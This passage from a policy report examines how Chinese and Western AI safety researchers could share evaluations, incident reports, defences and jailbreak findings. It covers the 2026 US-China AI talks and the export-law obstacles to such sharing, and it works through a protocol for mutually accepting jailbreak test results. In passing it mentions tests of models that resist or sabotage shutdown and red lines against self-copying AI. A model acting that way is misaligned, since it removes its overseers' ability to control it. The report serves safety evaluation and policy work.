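By these tests, Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier than the other areas of work. Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power went into a model. Protocols are written standards and procedures, which mostly set down what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues see more risk in shared infrastructure and evaluations but don't advise against either.

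This ranking is a considered opinion, not based on measurements, and it compares risks but not benefits. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution as an employer. Siddiqui works at Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists and so has a stake in cooperation. Verification also looks safe partly because little of it exists yet. According to Bucknall and colleagues, methods for proving that a language model meets a specification are severely underdeveloped, and methods for checking the use of computing power are at an early stage.

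### Seven kinds of exchange

Bucknall and colleagues don't rate the sharing of attacks or defences. The table applies their four questions to those as well, and the ratings in the last column are rough judgements.

| What is shared | What Chinese researchers could contribute | What a partner would reveal | How to check it | Benefit and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and thresholds | TC260's risk lists, Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines | Which risks it takes seriously | Compare the published texts, then test models against them | High benefit, low risk |
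| Incident reports | CNCERT's warnings, companies' records | Its own failures | Compare with outside tests and news reports | High benefit, moderate risk |
| Evaluation methods | Tests of agents, deception and shutdown | How it gets the best performance out of a model | Repeat the test on an open model | High benefit, low risk for most subjects |
| Benchmarks | Questions in Chinese, with disguises that translation misses | The questions, which developers may train on | Keep some questions secret and compare scores | Moderate benefit, low risk |
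| Defences | Protection against retraining, unlearning, guardrails for agents | Where its own models are weak | Attack the defended model | High benefit, low risk once published |
| Attack findings | Jailbreaks in Chinese, attacks on agents' add-on packages | A working attack | Ask the developer, then try the attack again | High benefit to the developer, high risk before a fix |
| Joint tests of models | Skilled testers and many open models | Tools, and access to any closed model | Run the same test separately and compare | High benefit, risk depends on the model |

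Agreeing on definitions requires few resources, and the other exchanges depend on it, but the difficulty varies greatly by subject. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid exposing secrets by working on evaluations of false or biased content. China and the United States would find it hardest to agree on definitions for such content, because one country may require a reply about Taiwan that the other considers false. Their definitions are much closer for biological weapons, but the test questions themselves can be sensitive.

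Online fraud and resistance to shutdown are easier topics to cooperate on, because neither government wants models that write scam messages or sabotage an off switch, and testing for either requires few state secrets. Chinese groups already have suitable methods, such as the shutdown tests that Concordia AI and Fangcun ran on DeepSeek's models.

Incident reports are useful because a government may mistake an accident for an attack. If a Chinese shipping company's AI agent malfunctioned and sent a rival country's port so many requests that its computers stopped working, quickly admitting the fault could prevent retaliation. But the rival would also learn that the company's safeguards had failed, and perhaps how to make them fail again. Bucknall and colleagues recommend first agreeing on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, and who receives which details.

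Nobody can prove that a partner has reported everything. But a country that hides incidents regularly will probably get caught. If outsiders have a 30% chance of noticing each hidden incident, and the chances are independent, the probability that they notice at least one of five is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

A country that hides only one incident has a 70% chance of going undetected, so the check is more useful for judging a partner's record over several years than for catching the single most important incident.

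Evaluation methods can improve a model as well as measure it. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, which improved both their tests and the product. A method for drawing out a model's full hacking ability would be equally useful to testers and hackers. Most jailbreak tests in this field measure refusals, so this problem affects them less.

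Each side could publish half of the questions in a shared benchmark and keep the other half private, so that developers can't train on all of them. A model that scores much better on the published half was probably trained on it.

The main risk in sharing defences is that safety work also makes models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which reduced harmful replies but also made chatbots more helpful. Most Chinese defence papers are already public, so reading and testing them gives away nothing new. A partner that reported which defences failed on its own models would help more, but would also reveal more about those models.

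Researchers should usually report an attack to the model's developer first. The developer can confirm receipt, and the researchers can retry the attack after the fix. These checks can't show whether a partner is withholding other attacks. For example, a country could share 20 harmless jailbreaks each year while withholding one that takes control of agents.

Joint tests are much easier if the two sides work separately. Bucknall and colleagues call it coordination when parties work separately towards an agreed goal, and collaboration when they do the work together. Two laboratories can coordinate by each testing the same open model and exchanging results. Full collaboration may require access to each other's testing systems, which someone could tamper with.

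### What the existing channels have produced

Ordinary academic work is the most productive channel for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese and American researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of co-authors for Americans, and was still ahead in the most recent complete data. Still, most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

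CnAISDA is the closest thing China has to a national AI safety institute, but it mainly represents the country abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models. Several members, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do test models, but under their own names.

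The network's relationship with the government is unclear, although its leaders have credibly claimed official support. Its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. One member, an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative help or to represent industry. By mid-2025 the network had given foreign institutes a point of contact and concerned Chinese experts more standing at home. A foreign institute that wants a test result still has to approach one of the members.

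The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, provides a common account of the evidence. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, took part in the interim edition of May 2024, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers. The review involves no testing. People in Chinese policy circles read it, and in May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited it as evidence that AI risk had become a global problem.

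The best-known dialogues between scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their 2024 meeting in Beijing proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves without approval or help people build weapons of mass destruction, and a later meeting in Venice called for research on verification. Scientists at these meetings can discuss subjects that diplomats avoid, but they can't commit a government or a company to anything. The meetings can influence policy only through participants who also advise officials.

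In March 2026, Zhou Bowen, chair of TC260's AI group, called for international recognition of test results, but no known agreement has followed. Recognition means that one country accepts another's test results without repeating the tests. Governments already do this for ordinary security products, such as firewalls, under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. About 30 countries belong, but China does not, and members have to recognise one another's certificates only up to a fairly low level of assurance. Language models also change more than firewalls, and a new version may be released before the certificate is issued.

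### The talks between China and the United States

The US and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their leaders agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped until 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree in Beijing to start an AI dialogue |
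| September | Officials hold a first dialogue in New York, during trade talks |
| 23–25 September | The leaders agree in Washington on regular talks and a channel for incidents |
| 19 November | The leaders discuss AI in Shenzhen |

After the May summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China. The official Chinese announcement gave no subject or timetable.

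The talks began about two months later than Bessent had expected. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying they took place within the eighth round of trade consultations. The ministry's spokesman said Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides. Both are economic officials, and neither runs a body that tests models.

Days later the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue. *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and that the next round will be in November. It also reports the agreement on a channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would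 meet by November. Xinhua's notice used "AI", although the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is the clearest link between the talks and the research in this field. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, the talks had not yet taken place. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

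Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but the scope of the agreement is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, to "major military actions". Only the first phrase clearly covers a drone choosing a target.

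Other accounts of Shenzhen also differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for coordination on AI risks and Trump for cooperation on superintelligence, with no specific safety mechanism. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is therefore weak evidence of a separate deal.

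None of these reports mentions a session of the dialogue itself. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November round. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A published agenda, a list of participants or an agreed definition of an incident would be much better evidence of progress than another statement by the leaders.

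### Obstacles to an exchange

The two countries define some risks differently, as the fraud and Taiwan examples show. Their institutions also lack obvious counterparts, because China divides testing and approval among several bodies. An agreement with Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, wouldn't bind the CAC.

American authority is also divided. Bessent leads the dialogue from the Treasury, while the Commerce Department controls chip exports and houses CAISI, the government's main testing body for AI. In November Bessent played down his differences with the commerce secretary over chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne. A promise to exchange test methods would need support from both departments, and probably from the companies whose models CAISI tests.

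Foreign organisations on the US Entity List can't receive goods, software or technology covered by American export rules unless the sender has a licence. The list includes Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology and the National University of Defense Technology. The Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. The academy belongs to CnAISDA, so an American institute that sends unpublished testing software to the network's members needs to know who will receive it.

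The list doesn't forbid co-authorship, and the export rules generally exempt published research. An American can read a Beihang paper on deception, criticise it and run its public code, but sending the same group an unpublished hacking tool could be a crime. Checking each exchange takes time, so universities may avoid listed institutions altogether, and the list probably discourages more work than it prohibits.

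Chinese law also restricts what can be shared with foreign organisations. The 2021 rules on security flaws in network products forbid anyone to share information about undisclosed flaws with a foreign organisation other than the product's provider. A Shanghai researcher who found a flaw in an American AI agent could therefore tell its developer, but couldn't tell CAISI until the flaw was public. It is unclear whether this rule, or the duty to report flaws within 48 hours, covers jailbreaks.

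China's AI export controls of October 2026 also limit what partners can share. Before a joint project starts, partners should get written advice on whether the controls cover altered model weights, attack code and unpublished test data. If they wait until the files are ready to send, they could waste a year's work. A project that uses only published questions and open models is much less likely to need permission from either government.

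### Broad cooperation, pressure and reciprocity

Supporters of broad cooperation argue that many dangers cross borders and that neither country can manage them alone. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wants to extend the 2024 nuclear agreement to other nuclear powers and add detailed rules for carrying it out. He also wants talks on terrorist misuse, deepfakes, loss of control over agents, jobs and climate change.

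Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former American officials reach a similar conclusion out of self-interest, because they think safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials can learn the same things about the United States, so both sides should be careful about what their experts say.

The case for broad cooperation is strongest for open science and weakest for a single agreement between governments. Broad cooperation already works fairly well through published papers, because researchers can choose a subject they agree on and seldom need a licence. Government talks with a broad agenda would face every obstacle at once. Talks on deepfakes would soon involve political speech, and talks on jobs would need ministries that know little about testing.

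Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, wants a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure". In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, but argues that China cares more about catching up and sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. He writes that the United States sent technical experts to Geneva, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

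McGuire put the American lead over China at eight months in spring 2026. He argues that tighter chip controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months, which would give China a reason to accept limits that also bind the United States. He thinks it would be worse to loosen controls and trust China to keep its promises, or to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. After that crisis, Washington and Moscow took only nine months to sign their first agreements on a hotline and nuclear tests.

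The events of 2026 fit part of McGuire's argument. The Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still met and discussed AI, so pressure and talks can coexist. But the pledge on military decisions is hard to check and requires little of China, so it doesn't show that pressure produces real concessions. China also placed the first dialogue inside trade consultations, whereas McGuire wanted talks that excluded export controls.

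His claims about verification are also in tension. He writes that an agreement now would be impossible to verify, but that if the American lead were much larger, superior American models would make China fear detection. He doesn't explain how those models would detect a secret training run, for example, and China might have more reason to hide one if it fell further behind. His proposal avoids most arguments over definitions, because both governments fear terrorists with biological weapons. It does less to address the lack of a single Chinese evaluator, and tighter export rules could make it harder to send testing tools even to a willing partner.

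Many Chinese experts also prefer narrow talks. Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposes exchanges on safety evaluation, terminology and incidents. She and McGuire could probably agree on much of an agenda, but they disagree about what should happen outside the talks. Xiao thinks the idea of an AI race increases mistrust and weakens the incentive to be safe.

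Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity. She includes model evaluation, red-teaming and incident reports among the things to share, but writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone. She also objects to using AI security as a reason to restrict open models or scientific exchange. Her position is the best suited to the obstacles to cooperation, because two laboratories can exchange comparable items without waiting for their governments to merge their rules. It fits less well with her wish to include developing countries, because including them would make every definition harder to agree on.

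Chinese views on slowing AI development are more mixed than official statements suggest. Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off", which assumes that development will go ahead. Some prominent scientists have gone further. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, signed the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Andrew Yao, a leading figure in CnAISDA, signed the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

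The Chinese government has a strong reason to resist a slowdown, because if China and the United States both stopped for a year, China would still be eight months behind. Singer and colleagues also found that China's leaders were prioritizing AI that promotes economic growth. A slowdown that applied only to the most capable models would bind American companies first and might be easier for Beijing to accept, but Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could stifle AI. For now, testing is a more practical subject for the two governments than a slowdown.

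### Accepting each other's jailbreak test

Suppose a Chinese laboratory and a foreign institute each test the same open Chinese model to see whether jailbreaks can make it help with online fraud. Neither side has to hand over a model, and both want to stop fraud. Before accepting each other's results, they would have to settle seven points.

1. **The model.** Both sides download the weights and compare a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They also fix the instructions given to the model, the randomness of its replies and whether guardrails are on.
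2. **The harm.** They might count a reply only if it contains a script or tool that someone could use to defraud a victim. A general explanation of how scams work would not count. They also have to leave out questions that concern only one country's rules. If a fifth of the Chinese questions were political and succeeded 60% of the time, while the others succeeded 20% of the time, the overall rate would be 28%.
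3. **The questions.** Each side writes half, in both languages, and sends the other a fingerprint of its file before testing begins. Neither can then change its questions after seeing the results.
4. **The attacks.** They agree on the jailbreaks, the number of attempts per question and whether attackers can adapt to the replies. Each side may hold back its best attack, so the result is a minimum.
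5. **The judge.** People from both sides mark the same sample of replies, which shows how often each automated judge is wrong.
6. **The tolerance.** They decide in advance how far the two results can differ, and who will investigate if the gap is larger.
7. **Publication.** They agree to tell the developer first and then publish both results by a fixed date, whatever they show.

The judge can easily decide the outcome. Let $q$ be the success rate that a judge reports, $s$ the share of real successes it catches, and $f$ the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. The estimated real rate is

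$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose each side asks 500 questions, once each, with these results.

| | Chinese laboratory | Foreign institute |
|---|---|---|
| Successes reported by the judge | 135 (27%) | 78 (15.6%) |
| Real successes that the judge catches | 95% | 70% |
| Failed attacks counted as successes | 10% | 2% |
| **Corrected attack success rate** | **20%** | **20%** |

If the two sides had set a limit of 25%, the model would have failed the Chinese test and passed the foreign one, even though it behaved the same way in both. After correction, the results agree. With samples of this size, two corrected rates could still differ by about 6.5 percentage points by chance, so a tolerance of two points would cause needless disputes. The real margin is somewhat larger because the two sides can only estimate how often their judges are wrong.

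At first, accepting a result would only mean that each laboratory treats the other's figure as sound and doesn't repeat the work. The CAC couldn't easily use the result in a filing, because the scored tests in GB/T 45654 don't require jailbreaks. CAISI could publish it, but doesn't license models for release in the United States. Regulators would have to add a jailbreak test to their own procedures before they could recognise a foreign one.

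Testing a closed model would need one more safeguard, because the testers could reach it only through the developer's service, and the developer could give them a more cautious version than the public gets. Each side could check for this by repeating some questions from ordinary accounts at times the developer didn't know in advance.
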